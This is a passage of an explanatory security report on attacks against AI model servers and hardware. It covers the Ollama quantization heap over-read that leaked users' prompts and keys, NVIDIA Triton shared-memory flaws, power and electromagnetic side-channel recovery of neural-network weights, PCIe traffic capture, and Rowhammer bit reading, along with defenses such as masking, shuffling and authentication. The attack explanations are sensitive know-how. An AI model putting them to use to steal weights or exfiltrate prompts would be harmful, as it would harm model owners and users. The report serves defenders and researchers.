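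*s* + *n* × *b* ≤ *F*

In the example, *n* × *b* is 2,000,000 but only 2,000 bytes follow *s*, so the server would reject the file. However, an attacker chooses the dimensions that make up *n*, and a product too large for a 64-bit integer wraps around to a smaller number, which might pass the test. A well-written program therefore checks for overflow first, and compares *n* × *b* with the buffer's length again just before using the buffer.

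### The missing check in Ollama

Cyera, the data-security company that found the flaw CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama, reports in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that the program has more than 100 million downloads from Docker Hub, a library of packaged software. Some companies use Ollama as a shared internal chatbot, so a single server process handles many employees' prompts.

The flaw is in quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, making a model smaller and faster but less accurate. A client can upload a model file in GGUF, a common format for language models, and ask Ollama to build a quantized model from it. Ollama converts each tensor first to 4-byte numbers and then to the requested format.

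In Ollama's source code before the fix, the function that loads a tensor's data from the file never checks that the buffer holds as many values as the tensor's declared shape implies. It converts that number of values even if the buffer holds fewer. The function does check whether loading failed, but the Go operation it uses returns a shorter buffer and no error when the file ends early.

Ollama then writes all the converted values, including those from other parts of the heap, to a new model file on disk. Most quantized formats round numbers so heavily that the stolen text would be unreadable. Cyera avoided this by requesting a conversion from 2-byte to 4-byte numbers, which can be reversed exactly.

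The attacker still had to retrieve the file. Ollama can upload a model to a registry, a server that hosts models for download, and it took the registry's address from the model's name. An attacker who created a model could therefore choose a name that sent the upload to their own server. Neither creating nor uploading a model required a password, and the whole attack took three requests.

In Cyera's demonstration, three people on different machines chatted with Llama 3.1 on one Ollama server. Cyera uploaded a file that declared 1 million values but contained only a fraction of them. The model file Cyera got back contained users' prompts, system prompts (an operator's standing instructions) from other models, and environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts).

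Operators often keep access keys in environment variables, and the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the official record of the flaw, lists keys among the data that may leak. Cyera also warns about proprietary code, customer contracts and the output of coding tools such as Claude Code when engineers connect them to Ollama. It did not demonstrate any of these, but the inference is sound because all such text passes through the server's heap, as do retrieved passages. (The database that supplies those passages can have memory flaws of its own, as with pgvector, which a later section covers.)

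Cyera's demonstration does not establish its claim that an attacker can extract the entire heap. One million 2-byte values cover at most 2 MB, which is enough for more than 600 prompts of 500 words. A larger declared size covers more, but the loop only reads forward from the buffer, and the server may crash if the loop reaches memory not assigned to it. Repeated attempts would probably start from different places. The evidence suggests that an attacker can extract large samples of the heap, but not that a full copy is guaranteed.

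### How many servers strangers could reach

Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet in May 2026, but it did not explain how it arrived at the figure or how many of those servers ran a vulnerable version. The number of servers open to this attack was probably lower. The Hacker News, a security news site, did not distinguish reachable servers from vulnerable ones when it reported that the flaw likely affected more than 300,000 servers. The estimate excludes servers reachable only from a company's own network, where an employee or an intruder could send the same three requests.

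According to Ollama's FAQ, the server listens by default on 127.0.0.1, port 11434, so it accepts connections only from the same machine. The CVE Program's record and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* give the same default address. Cyera disagrees, and attributes the large number of reachable servers to Ollama listening on all network interfaces by default, which would let any machine with a route to the server connect.

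Operators therefore have to open the server to the network themselves, but they often have an ordinary reason to do so. For example, a program inside a container cannot reach an Ollama server that listens only on the host's local address, because "localhost" inside the container means the container itself. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for the container-management system Kubernetes, addresses this problem in its guide *Connecting the adk-agent to Ollama on Linux* by making Ollama listen on all interfaces. Without a firewall, this can also let in everyone else on the network. One of the Docker commands in Ollama's FAQ also publishes port 11434, which under Docker's usual settings opens it on every interface of the host. Cyera may have had such installations in mind.

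The default address gives limited protection even on a personal computer, because browsers, code editors and other local programs can still send requests to it, according to NewMaxx's security bulletin *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (2026).

### Why a memory-safe language did not prevent the leak

Go is a memory-safe language, meaning it normally prevents a program from reading outside its buffers. It records each buffer's length and checks every access against it while the program runs. If an access falls outside the buffer, Go stops the operation and often the whole program.

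Ollama's quantization code bypassed this protection in two places. If the uploaded file contained 4-byte numbers, the function used Go's "unsafe" package to treat the raw bytes as numbers without copying them. This operation requires the programmer to supply a length, and Ollama used the one computed from the file's header. Go still checked every access, but against a length the attacker had chosen. For other types of number, including the 2-byte type in Cyera's demonstration, the function passed the buffer and the declared count to a conversion routine in ggml, a library written in C, which does not check accesses against a buffer's length.

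Programmers write code like this because copying gigabytes of weights takes time and much of the fastest code for running models is in C, C++ or GPU languages. Ollama's *Commit graph*, a log of changes to the code, suggests that the vulnerable function dates from May 2025, when the developers moved part of the quantization logic into Go and had it call ggml for the calculations. Memory safety then depends on the code that passes data between the languages, which is where Ollama needed the length check.

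Two later flaws in Ollama suggest that the language's checks do help where programmers leave them in place. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65315* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a model file of under 1 KB that declares enormous lengths for text fields and lists. Ollama tries to reserve that much memory without comparing it with the size of the file, and the server crashes. The CVE Program's *Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes an array position that Ollama did not check properly, which also results in a loss of service. Both flaws resemble the earlier mistake because the program used an outside number without checking it, but neither entry describes a leak.

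llama.cpp, which also loads GGUF files, is written in C and C++ and has no such safety net. Its developers have to write every one of these checks by hand.

### The fix and the delay in announcing it

Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on 2 February 2026. Its timeline describes the fix as a proposal that Ollama shared on 25 February, and other accounts give the same day as the release date. Ollama's log dates the change to 24 February at 21:52, in a time zone four hours behind UTC. That was 01:52 on 25 February in UTC, so both dates are correct. (Cyera's timeline is not reliable in every detail, since it also has an entry for 29 February 2026, a day that did not exist.)

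Ollama version 0.17.1 contains the fix. According to the CVE Program's record, Ollama now checks that each tensor's declared position and size fit inside the file, and checks the length again before the unsafe read.

Few users would have known that they needed the update. Ollama's log lists the change as "ggml: ensure tensor size is valid", with no mention of security. The release notes for 0.17.1, reproduced in Iron Bank's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, list changes such as support for a new model family and better memory use, but omit the flaw. On 26 February, Cyera warned Ollama that users would not see the urgency of an update that was not labelled as a security fix. Cyera first asked MITRE for a CVE number, but MITRE had not issued one by late April, and Cyera turned to another authority, Echo. The CVE Program published the record on 4 May, almost ten weeks after the fix.

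Iron Bank, the US Department of Defense's repository of security-hardened software containers, gives an idea of the consequences. Its Ollama package was still at version 0.12.11 when someone proposed updating it to 0.24.0, even though its maintainers could be expected to watch for security updates. NewMaxx gives 0.23.2 as the current version on 10 May, so the package apparently went without the fix for more than ten weeks after it became available.

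On 4 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. NewMaxx had found no confirmed victims by 10 May, but notes that the attack causes no crash and leaves no error in the server's log. The lack of known victims is therefore only weak evidence that nobody used the flaw.

### The related report, CVE-2026-5757

A second researcher, Jeremy Brown, found what looks like the same bug, now CVE-2026-5757, with the help of AI tools. According to CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), Ollama takes the number of values from an uploaded file without checking it, reads past the buffer during quantization, and can upload the result to an attacker's server. CERT/CC notified Ollama on 9 February, a week after Cyera's report, but received no answer. When CERT/CC published the note on 22 April, it wrote that no patch was available.

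The CVE Program's *There exists an unauthenticated remote information disclosure vulnerability in Ollama's model quantization* (2026), published on 26 June, lists version 0.13.5 as affected but no fixed version. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5757* recommends restricting network access and does not mention a patch. NewMaxx wrote in May that neither Ollama nor CERT/CC had said whether version 0.17.1 fixes this flaw as well.

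The fix in Ollama 0.17.1 very probably also stops the leak that CERT/CC described. CERT/CC attributes that leak to the "unsafe" operation, while Cyera's demonstration used the C routine. In Ollama's source code, these are alternative branches of one short function, and both take their length from the same declared shape. According to the CVE Program, the new length check comes before the unsafe read. The version named in the record is also older than 0.17.1. The severity scores differ (9.1 out of 10 for Cyera's report and 7.5 for Brown's) only because one scorer assumed that the bug could also make the server unavailable.

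Some doubt remains because CERT/CC also mentions writing outside the buffer, and the record for Brown's finding lists "use after free", where a program uses memory it has already released. In its description, CERT/CC does not explain how either would happen. Operators should still install 0.17.1 or later, and should keep untrusted users from uploading models until someone confirms that CVE-2026-5757 is fixed.

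Two groups found the bug within about a week of each other, which also suggests that it was not hard to find. Others may have found it earlier and told nobody.

### The Triton chain

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server runs models built with many machine-learning frameworks. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes three flaws that Wiz reported in May 2025 (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334). An attacker who could send requests to Triton could combine the flaws without logging in.

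Triton's Python backend runs models written in Python, and several other backends depend on it. The backend starts a separate process for the model's code and exchanges data with it through shared memory, a region that several processes can access if they know its name. Wiz found that an unusually large request made the backend fail and return an error message containing the region's full name.

A client can avoid sending large arrays over the network by placing its input in a shared memory region and giving Triton the region's name. Triton then reads the input from that region, and can also write the output to a shared region. It did not check whether a region belonged to the client, so an attacker who supplied the leaked name could read and change the backend's private data through ordinary requests.

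Up to this point, Triton has failed to check who owns the region but has stayed within its bounds, so the leak isn't a buffer over-read. However, the region also contains pointers, which are memory addresses that the backend follows, and Wiz reports that an attacker who alters them can make the server access memory outside the region. Wiz describes ways to use this to run the attacker's own code on the server, but withheld the details. NVIDIA released version 25.07 with the fixes and published a security bulletin on 4 August 2025.

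Later that month, the Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server LoadFromSharedMemory Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) described a true over-read in the same product, which two researchers had found for the hacking contest Pwn2Own. A function that loads data from shared memory did not properly check values supplied by the client, so it could read past the end of a data structure. Again, the attacker did not need a password, and could combine this flaw with others to run code with full administrator rights. NVIDIA has fixed the flaw. The advisory does not specify what data an attacker could obtain from the over-read alone.

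### Whether these bugs leaked weights

None of these reports shows anyone recovering a model's weights. Cyera's demonstration produced prompts, system prompts and environment variables. *CVE-2026-5757*, an entry in the security vendor SentinelOne's database, lists "model data" among the things that may leak but gives no example. Wiz lists model theft as a possible result of the Triton chain, which is reasonable because an intruder who controls the server can copy the weight file, whether or not the leaked memory contains any weights.

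An Ollama leak could expose model weights because the quantization function loads a whole tensor into the heap before converting it. If one client is converting a private model while another exploits the flaw, part of a tensor from that model might be next to the attacker's buffer. At 2 MB per attempt, though, collecting all of a 14 GB model would take about 7,000 non-overlapping leaks, each timed to catch the right tensor. Weights already in the GPU's own memory, or in a separate process, are not in the server's heap.

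Ollama's lack of a password is probably a greater danger to weights than the over-read. A stranger who can make a server upload models to an address they choose may be able to obtain the models stored on its disk, complete and correctly labelled, without any memory bug. Go's package index, pkg.go.dev (2026), listed missing authentication for model management as a known flaw in Ollama 0.16.2. Version 0.17.1 corrects the length check but does not add a password.

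### Protections

To remove the cause of over-reads, a server should check every length, count and position in an uploaded file against the data actually present before it reserves memory or passes the data to C code. The July crashes show that Ollama's February fix covered the sizes of tensors but not the lengths of text fields and lists in the same files.

Fuzz testing can help developers find checks they forgot to write. A fuzzer generates thousands or millions of slightly damaged inputs and feeds them to the software. An over-read of a few bytes often causes no visible error, so testers usually combine the fuzzer with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which reports accesses outside a buffer. A fuzzer aimed at the quantization function would probably have quickly produced a GGUF file whose declared shape does not match its data, because this is a very simple kind of damage.

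Authentication protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. NewMaxx advises operators to restrict network access before they install the update, because another bug in the file-handling code would expose an open server again. The CVE Program's record recommends a reverse proxy, a server that sits in front of Ollama and requires a login for creating and uploading models. For a company chatbot, reserving those two functions for administrators would be sensible, because employees don't need them to ask questions and an ordinary login would not stop a dishonest employee from using the flaw. Limits on outgoing connections, covered in a later section, make it harder to send the leaked file off the server.

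Splitting a server into separate processes reduces what an over-read can reach. For example, a server could convert uploaded models in a short-lived process that never receives prompts or access keys. The bug would remain, but the leaked bytes would come from a process that holds little sensitive data. This protection can fail if the processes share memory. Triton ran its model code in a separate process, but that process shared a region of memory with the server, and other clients could use the region once they learned its name.

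A leaked access key still works after the server is updated to a fixed version, so Cyera advises anyone whose server was reachable from the internet to assume its keys have leaked and replace them. There is no equivalent fix for leaked prompts. To find out whether a leak occurred, NewMaxx suggests searching proxy or network logs for model uploads to unfamiliar addresses, because the attacker has to send the file somewhere.

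## Recovering weights from power use and electromagnetic signals

Someone with physical access to a device can try to recover the weights of a model running on it through side channels such as power use and electromagnetic emission. A chip draws current when its transistors switch, and the changing current gives off an electromagnetic signal. How many transistors switch depends partly on the numbers being processed, so both the power use and the signal carry a little information about those numbers. Researchers have used this since the 1990s to extract secret keys from smart cards. In *CSI-NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) applied the method to neural networks. They recovered weights from microcontrollers, the simple processors in household devices, running at 20 and 84 MHz.

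### Correlation analysis, step by step

A layer of a neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. The chip cannot do this in a single step, so it keeps a running total in a register:

*sⱼ* = *sⱼ₋₁* + *wⱼ* × *xⱼ*

Each new total, or partial sum, includes one new weight, *wⱼ*, so an attacker who knows the inputs and has already found the earlier weights only has to find *wⱼ*. This makes the attack feasible because finding nine 8-bit weights one at a time means testing only 9 × 256 = 2,304 candidates, rather than 2⁷² possible combinations.

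The attacker first runs the model on many known inputs and records a trace for each run, a series of measurements of the signal over time. The attacker then picks one of the 256 possible values for the weight, calculates the partial sum it would have produced for each input, and predicts the strength of the signal from that sum. One common prediction is the Hamming weight, the number of 1s in the binary form of the partial sum. Another is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that flip when the new partial sum overwrites the old one.

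Pearson's correlation coefficient then measures how well the predictions match the measurements:

*r* = Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)(*tᵢ* − *t̄*) / √[Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²]

Here *pᵢ* is the prediction for input *i*, *tᵢ* is the measurement taken when the chip computes the partial sum, and *p̄* and *t̄* are the averages. The result lies between −1 and 1. Doubling every measurement or adding the same constant to each does not change it, so the attacker does not need to know how much signal one bit produces. The attacker repeats the calculation for all 256 candidates and keeps the one with the highest correlation.

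In this invented example, the true weight is 11, the register starts at zero, and the measurements contain a little noise. The last three columns show how many 1s each guess predicts.

| Input | Measured signal | Guess 11 | Guess 6 | Guess 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 17.6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 18.4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 12 | 14.2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
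| **Correlation** | | **0.99** | **0.91** | **−0.26** |

The guess of 6 is wrong but scores 0.91 by luck, because six measurements are too few to separate 256 candidates. More measurements would lower its score, but they would not separate 11 from 22, 44 or 88, which tie with it exactly because doubling a binary number shifts its 1s without changing how many there are. The tie breaks once the register holds an earlier total. If it holds 5 and the input is 1, guesses of 11 and 22 give totals of 16 and 27, which contain one and four 1s in binary. The first weight in a sum can therefore be harder to identify than later ones.

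### BarraCUDA and the Jetson boards

GPUs are a much harder target than microcontrollers because they run many threads at once, and every thread adds to the signal. Earlier physical attacks on GPUs had recovered a model's architecture but not its weights. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) reported the first recovery of weights from a GPU. The attack worked on the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, two small NVIDIA computers for devices such as robots and cameras.

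The researchers targeted EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier. They removed each board's heatsink, cooled the chip with a fan and placed a probe next to capacitors near it. They assumed the attacker knows the network's architecture and owns an identical board. They disassembled the GPU's code to work out the order in which the GPU adds up the products. They then ran the network on a board they controlled, sometimes with a fixed value for one weight and sometimes with random values, and looked for the moments when the two sets of signals differed. An attacker would measure the victim's board at those same moments.

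On the Jetson Nano, the weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16). Limiting the search to values between −5 and 5 left about 35,000 candidates per weight. The attacker had to know the inputs but did not have to choose them, and needed up to 20 million traces. On the Orin Nano, the weights were 8-bit integers (INT8), and the attacker needed 300,000 traces on average and at most 3 million.

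With integer weights, the Orin Nano multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds the products in one instruction, so a partial sum can depend on four unknown weights at once. The first layer of the test network avoided this problem because its input had only one channel. For another type of layer, the researchers chose inputs in which three of every four values were zero, which left one weight to guess.

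Collecting the traces took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano, and aligning them took another day or two. After that, the researchers could recover one FP16 weight every six minutes or one INT8 weight every five. They list 9,564 recovered parameters from two layers on the Jetson Nano and 316 from one layer on the Orin Nano.

At the INT8 rate, recovering the example model's 7 billion weights would take about 66,600 years in a single run. The work is easy to divide, so 100,000 parallel runs would take about eight months. But these estimates exclude the time needed for measurements and assume that every weight is as easy to recover as one in the first layer. In deeper INT8 layers, the attacker has to recover four weights at once, which raises the number of candidates from 256 to 2³², a nearly 17-million-fold increase. Horvath and colleagues considered full extraction of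 even EfficientNet-B0 beyond their own computing resources, but within those of a well-funded company or state.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. This advice does little to help a company that sells devices containing its model, because a buyer who wants to extract the weights already has physical access.

### Kraken's stronger signals

Three years later, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the Orin Nano again in *Kraken*. This time the network ran on the GPU's Tensor Cores, which multiply blocks of numbers in one instruction and do much of the computation in language models. The chip also ran at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz.

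BarraCUDA predicted the signal of a single thread and treated all the others as noise. On a Tensor Core, however, the same weight is multiplied by 16 different inputs at once. Kraken adds up the bit flips predicted for all 16, so its prediction accounts for more of the signal that the probe picks up.

The second improvement, called a higher-order attack, combines measurements from different moments in one trace. An image network slides each small grid of weights across the picture, so the same weight affects the signal at several moments. For two such moments, the researchers added the two predictions, squared the sum of the two measurements, and calculated the correlation between the results.

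The researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, again by setting three of every four inputs to zero. The paper gives two different averages for the number of traces needed with the first improvement alone, 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. When the researchers combined three moments, the correct value of one weight ranked first after just over 10,000 traces. They contrast their results with the millions of traces that BarraCUDA needed, but BarraCUDA's average for INT8 weights was 300,000. Against that figure, the average gain was at most threefold, and the best example was about thirty times better. Even the smaller gain matters, because Tensor Cores are noisier and closer to what modern models run on.

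### Measuring an RTX 4090 from a metre away

Horvath and colleagues also tested whether weights leak without a probe on the chip. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, on an unmodified RTX 4090 desktop graphics card. They recorded the card's electromagnetic signal with an antenna and a software-defined radio tuned to 2,565 MHz, the card's usual boost frequency. The antenna stood either 25 cm from the chip or 100 cm away behind glass. Each generated token appeared as a separate stretch of the recording, so an eavesdropper could count the tokens in an answer.

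Recovering weights was much harder. The researchers targeted one weight in each of three matrices in the first layer and assumed they already knew the seven weights before it. This left 5,106 candidates. They collected 2 million traces from 100 cm away, repeating each of 4,000 inputs 500 times. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

This is good evidence that a GPU's weights affect a signal that someone can pick up across a desk, but the researchers acknowledge that it is not yet a way to steal a model. Without the seven known weights, the search would be up to 2³² times larger. The attacker would also have to hold seven inputs constant while varying the eighth, which can't be done with a language model because it turns every token into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication. Setting inputs to zero, the method that worked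 on the Jetson boards, fails for the same reason. An attacker might need to recover far fewer weights if the victim had fine-tuned a public model, as discussed in the next section.

### Why methods from cryptography transfer badly

All of these attacks recovered weights near the start of a network. Researchers from both Jetson projects then worked with others to test whether the method extends to a complete network. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), they simulated an attacker who receives the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every partial sum, without noise, which is a cleaner signal than any real attacker would have. Under these conditions, fewer than ten traces reveal the full key of AES, the most widely used cipher, but 150,000 traces still left errors in several layers of a trained eight-layer image classifier with about 550,000 weights.

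Rounding is one reason. Between 8 and 16, FP16 numbers are spaced 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart. Suppose the running total is 8, the input is 1, and the attacker is deciding between a weight of 0.5 and the next representable weight, about 0.5005. The totals should be 8.5 and 8.5005, but the chip rounds both to 8.5. The attacker would then expect the same signal from both guesses and could not use this input to tell them apart. In the simulation, neighbouring guesses for the second weight in a sum gave the same total for about half of the inputs. Late in a long sum, when the total had grown large, they gave the same total for almost all inputs. Cipher designers, by contrast, make sure that a small change in the key thoroughly changes the result.

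Weights in deeper layers are also harder to recover, because correlation needs inputs that vary, and the values that reach those layers differ less from one image to the next. A classifier gradually discards the details of an image until only the category is left, and many layers replace negative numbers with zero. If an input is zero for every image, its weight never affects the total, so no number of traces will reveal it.

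These effects also cast doubt on how researchers had tested such attacks. BarraCUDA used random weights and random inputs, as cryptographers do with keys and messages. When Qaiss and colleagues drew weights at random between −5 and 5, the values inside the network became too large for FP16 from the fourth layer on. With the random weights that programmers normally use before training, the values shrank towards zero. In both cases, recovery failed for every weight from the fourth or fifth layer on. Recovery worked much deeper into the network with trained weights and ordinary photographs.

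An attacker may not need every weight to be exact. With only 5,000 noise-free traces, Qaiss and colleagues built a copy of the small classifier that was as accurate as the original, at about 84%. Rounding helps here, because small errors in the weights often disappear before they affect the output. Larger networks needed many more traces:

| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for an equally accurate copy |
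|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights, so the difference between them comes mainly from depth. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 with 200,000 traces already cost more than $5,000 in computing. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers.

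The researchers then added noise to match the Jetson measurements, adjusting it until a simulated attack with 12.24 million traces performed about as well as BarraCUDA had. The simulated attack recovered 86% of the weights in the first layer and 76% in the second. It followed the original method and guessed each weight using the true values of all earlier ones, which a real attacker would not know. When the simulated attacker had to rely on its own earlier guesses and the target was a trained network, it recovered only 34% of the first layer and under 2% of the second.

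Given that result, the rate of one weight every five or six minutes should be read as the time needed to test the candidates for one weight when everything before it is already correct. However, the noise level is an indirect estimate, and the simulation did not combine several moments in a trace, whereas Kraken does. Integer weights might also be easier to recover, because adding integers involves no rounding, but Qaiss and colleagues left that question open.

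### An exact floating-point weight

On a simple processor, an attacker can recover every bit of a single floating-point weight. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, measured the power use of an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller running a network with 67 weights. They tried to recover the first weight in the first layer, which they had set to 1.43. The chip stored it as a 32-bit floating-point number, so there were about 4.3 billion possible values.

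The researchers chose between the candidates by comparing probabilities instead of using correlation. Before the attack, they recorded 50,000 traces while the board ran with known random weights. From these, they learned the typical power use at five moments in the calculation for each possible number of 1s in the product. During the attack, they scored each candidate by how probable it made the measured power use, and added up the scores over many traces.

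To avoid testing all 4.3 billion values, they searched in three stages:

1. They tested 40,001 values between −2 and 2, looking only at the leading bits of each product, and kept the six best.
2. They searched more finely around each of the six, with 201 values apiece, and kept the best one.
3. They tested 22,550 exact 32-bit numbers, using all the bits of the product. These included the neighbours of the best value, together with versions of them that were doubled or halved several times or had the opposite sign.

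The third stage needs the doubled and halved versions because of the tie in the earlier example. Five of the six values that survived the first stage were look-alikes of 1.43, such as 0.715 and −1.43. The attack tested fewer than 64,000 candidates in total.

Fillo and colleagues repeated the attack 100 times on random selections from 5,000 traces. It found the exact weight in 99% of attempts with 171 traces, and in all of them with 263 or more. Every attempt targeted the same weight, so these percentages do not show how often the method would succeed across a whole network. The first weight is also a favourable target, because the attacker chooses its input directly and no earlier total can round away the difference between two guesses. The result is therefore compatible with the failures in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, which arose mostly in long sums and deep layers. The researchers also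 used the same board to prepare and carry out the attack, whereas a thief would have to prepare on a different one.

### Shielding, shuffling and masking

Metal shielding would stop the kind of eavesdropping Kraken tested on the RTX 4090, but it does less against an owner who can open the case. Against such an owner, BarraCUDA suggests shuffling, in which the chip multiplies the weights in a different random order each time, so the attacker can't tell which weight is being used at a given moment. For FP16 networks, it also proposes starting each sum with the bias, a constant that is normally added at the end. The attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from 2¹⁶ to 2³².

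Masking, another method from cryptography, splits each secret value into random shares. To mask an 8-bit weight of 11, the chip draws a random number from 0 to 255, say 200, as the first share. It then computes a second share so that the two add up to 11 after wrapping around at 256. The second share is 67, because 200 + 67 = 267 = 256 + 11. The chip multiplies each share by the input separately and adds the results only in masked form. For the next input it draws a new number, say 90, and the second share becomes 177. Each share on its own is random, so the signal from one share does not correlate with the weight.

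Splitting each value into two shares adds work, because the chip has to do every multiplication twice and keep producing random numbers. The chip can multiply by an input and add using each share separately, but it can't replace negative numbers with zero that way, because neither share alone shows whether the full value is negative. That step needs special circuits or a long series of operations. Horvath and colleagues warn that the slowdown may be unacceptable in systems that have to react in real time.

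An attacker can also combine the signals from both shares, since together they still determine the weight. Cryptographers originally developed higher-order attacks to combine shares in this way, and Kraken uses the same idea to reduce the number of traces it needs. Masking with two shares therefore means an attack takes more effort, but doesn't rule it out. Splitting each value into more shares makes them harder to combine but slows the chip down further.

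### Protecting Edge TPUs that are already in use

Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs neural networks in small devices, cannot use these methods as it stands. According to Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *No TPU Left Behind*, masking requires changes to the hardware, and shuffling assumes that the chip performs its multiplications one after another. (The Edge TPU also leaks its models' architecture, which the TPUXtract attack exploits and a later section covers.)

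An alternative defense randomizes the weights without splitting them into shares. The developer trains several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights. For each batch of training examples, the program picks a version of each layer at random, so that any combination will work. Training also favors versions that differ from one another. Once deployed, the device picks a version of each layer at random for each input. Measurements from many runs therefore mix the signals of different weights, which weakens the correlation with any one of them.

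The Edge TPU has no instruction for choosing between alternatives, so the researchers made it choose by arithmetic. It multiplies the selected version by 1 and the others by 0, then adds them up. For the layers that slide a grid of weights across an image, it has to compute the output of every version before discarding all but one. This explains much of the cost:

| Network and protection | Change in accuracy | Training time | Time per input | Model size |
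|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 2 versions | +0.6 points | 1.9× | 3.4× | 2.3× |
| Digit classifier, 8 versions | −0.5 points | 30.1× | 5.1× | 4.3× |
| Small image classifier, 2 versions | −0.5 points | 2.4× | 2.6× | 2.1× |
| EfficientNet, 3 versions of the first two layers | −0.3 points | 2.7× | 3.2× | 1.04× |

The protection hardly reduces accuracy, but it slows the network down. With only two of its layers protected, EfficientNet took 62 milliseconds per image instead of 20, so it could no longer keep up with a camera that records 30 frames per second.

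Kurian and colleagues measured the remaining leakage with a t-test, which compares the signals from a fixed input with those from random inputs. By convention, a score above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. With two versions, the peak score of the digit classifier's second layer fell from 312 to 101, but the first layer's peak fell only from 155 to 152. They attribute the first layer's high score to the inputs, which the method does not hide. With eight versions trained to be as different as possible, scores for most of the second layer fell below 4.5, while the first layer's score still peaked at 42.

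Those last scores come from 20,000 traces, while the test with two versions used 100,000. For the same leak, a t-score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so part of the improvement comes from the smaller sample. The tests measure whether a leak is detectable, not how many traces an attacker would need to recover a weight. A leak that scores 4.5 with 20,000 traces would score about 55 with 3 million, the most BarraCUDA needed to recover a weight on the Orin Nano.

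## Reading weights directly from memory, and how much of a model an attacker needs

An attacker who measures power use or electromagnetic signals has to infer each weight from thousands or millions of measurements. Other attackers read the bits directly, either by recording the weights on their way to the GPU or by exploiting a physical weakness of memory chips called Rowhammer. One of these attacks took ten days to collect most of the leading bits of a small image classifier, while another copied every weight of a language model with about 7 billion weights in a minute and a half.

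### Recording the traffic between the CPU and the GPU

In most servers and desktop computers, the GPU is a separate card that exchanges data with the host over a PCI Express (PCIe) connection. The weights cross this connection when the host loads the model, and so do the commands that tell the GPU which kernels to run. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone who records this traffic can rebuild the whole model.

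In one scenario, a company sells devices containing its private model, such as surveillance cameras or self-driving systems. A buyer who wants to stop paying the yearly licence fee has physical access to the device. Even if the company has encrypted the disk and protected the host's memory with SGX, data still travel unencrypted over the PCIe connection. The buyer can insert a protocol analyzer, a commercial instrument for testing hardware, and record all the traffic.

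Interpreting the recording was the hard part, because NVIDIA did not document the format of the commands, the packets arrived out of order, and only 1–2% of them were useful. The traffic also did not include the type of layer the GPU was computing. The researchers therefore first ran models they already knew on the same kind of card. Each type of layer used its own GPU kernels, so they could build a database that linked each kernel's code to a layer type. The database also recorded where in a command to find the layer's dimensions and the address of its weights. During the attack, they put the victim's packets in order, looked up each kernel and followed the addresses to the weights.

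Zhu and colleagues tested three NVIDIA cards (a GeForce GT 730, a GTX 1080 Ti and an RTX 2080 Ti) and three image classifiers, the largest with 15.0 million weights. They rebuilt each model from the traffic produced by classifying a single image, which took 5 to 17 minutes per model. On 10,000 test images, every copy was exactly as accurate as its original. Zhu and colleagues also report recovering hyperparameters, but the ones they list, such as the number and size of filters, describe the architecture. Training hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, do not appear in the traffic.

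The analyzer's storage limited the size of the model that could be recorded. It held 4 GB in each direction, and a 500 MB classifier produced slightly more traffic than that because the GPU and the connection add a lot of other data. If this overhead grew in proportion, the 14 GB example model would produce over 112 GB, too much even for the 64 GB analyzer that the researchers mention as an upgrade. They suggest recording a few layers at a time and joining the pieces, but did not try it. An owner can restart the device and record again as often as necessary, so a patient attacker might well overcome this limit.

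Encrypting the connection removes the leak. Ordinary GPUs could not do this in 2020, but a later section covers newer ones that can. Zhu and colleagues also considered disguising the commands, but concluded that this would only make decoding harder. The attack matters much less for a model that runs only in its owner's data centre.

### Inferring bits from memory errors

A computer's main memory consists of rows of cells, each of which stores one bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. Accessing a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program accesses the same row repeatedly and fast enough, some neighbouring cells lose enough charge to flip their bits. Researchers call this effect Rowhammer.

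Most Rowhammer attacks corrupt data, but *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy et al., 2021) used the effect to read weights. The attack works because a vulnerable cell usually flips only if the cells directly above and below it both hold the opposite value. Suppose the attacker sets a vulnerable cell to 0 and the cell below it to 1, while the cell above holds one bit of a weight in the victim's model. The attacker repeatedly accesses the outer two rows and then checks the middle cell. If it has flipped to 1, the victim's bit is 1; otherwise, the bit is 0.

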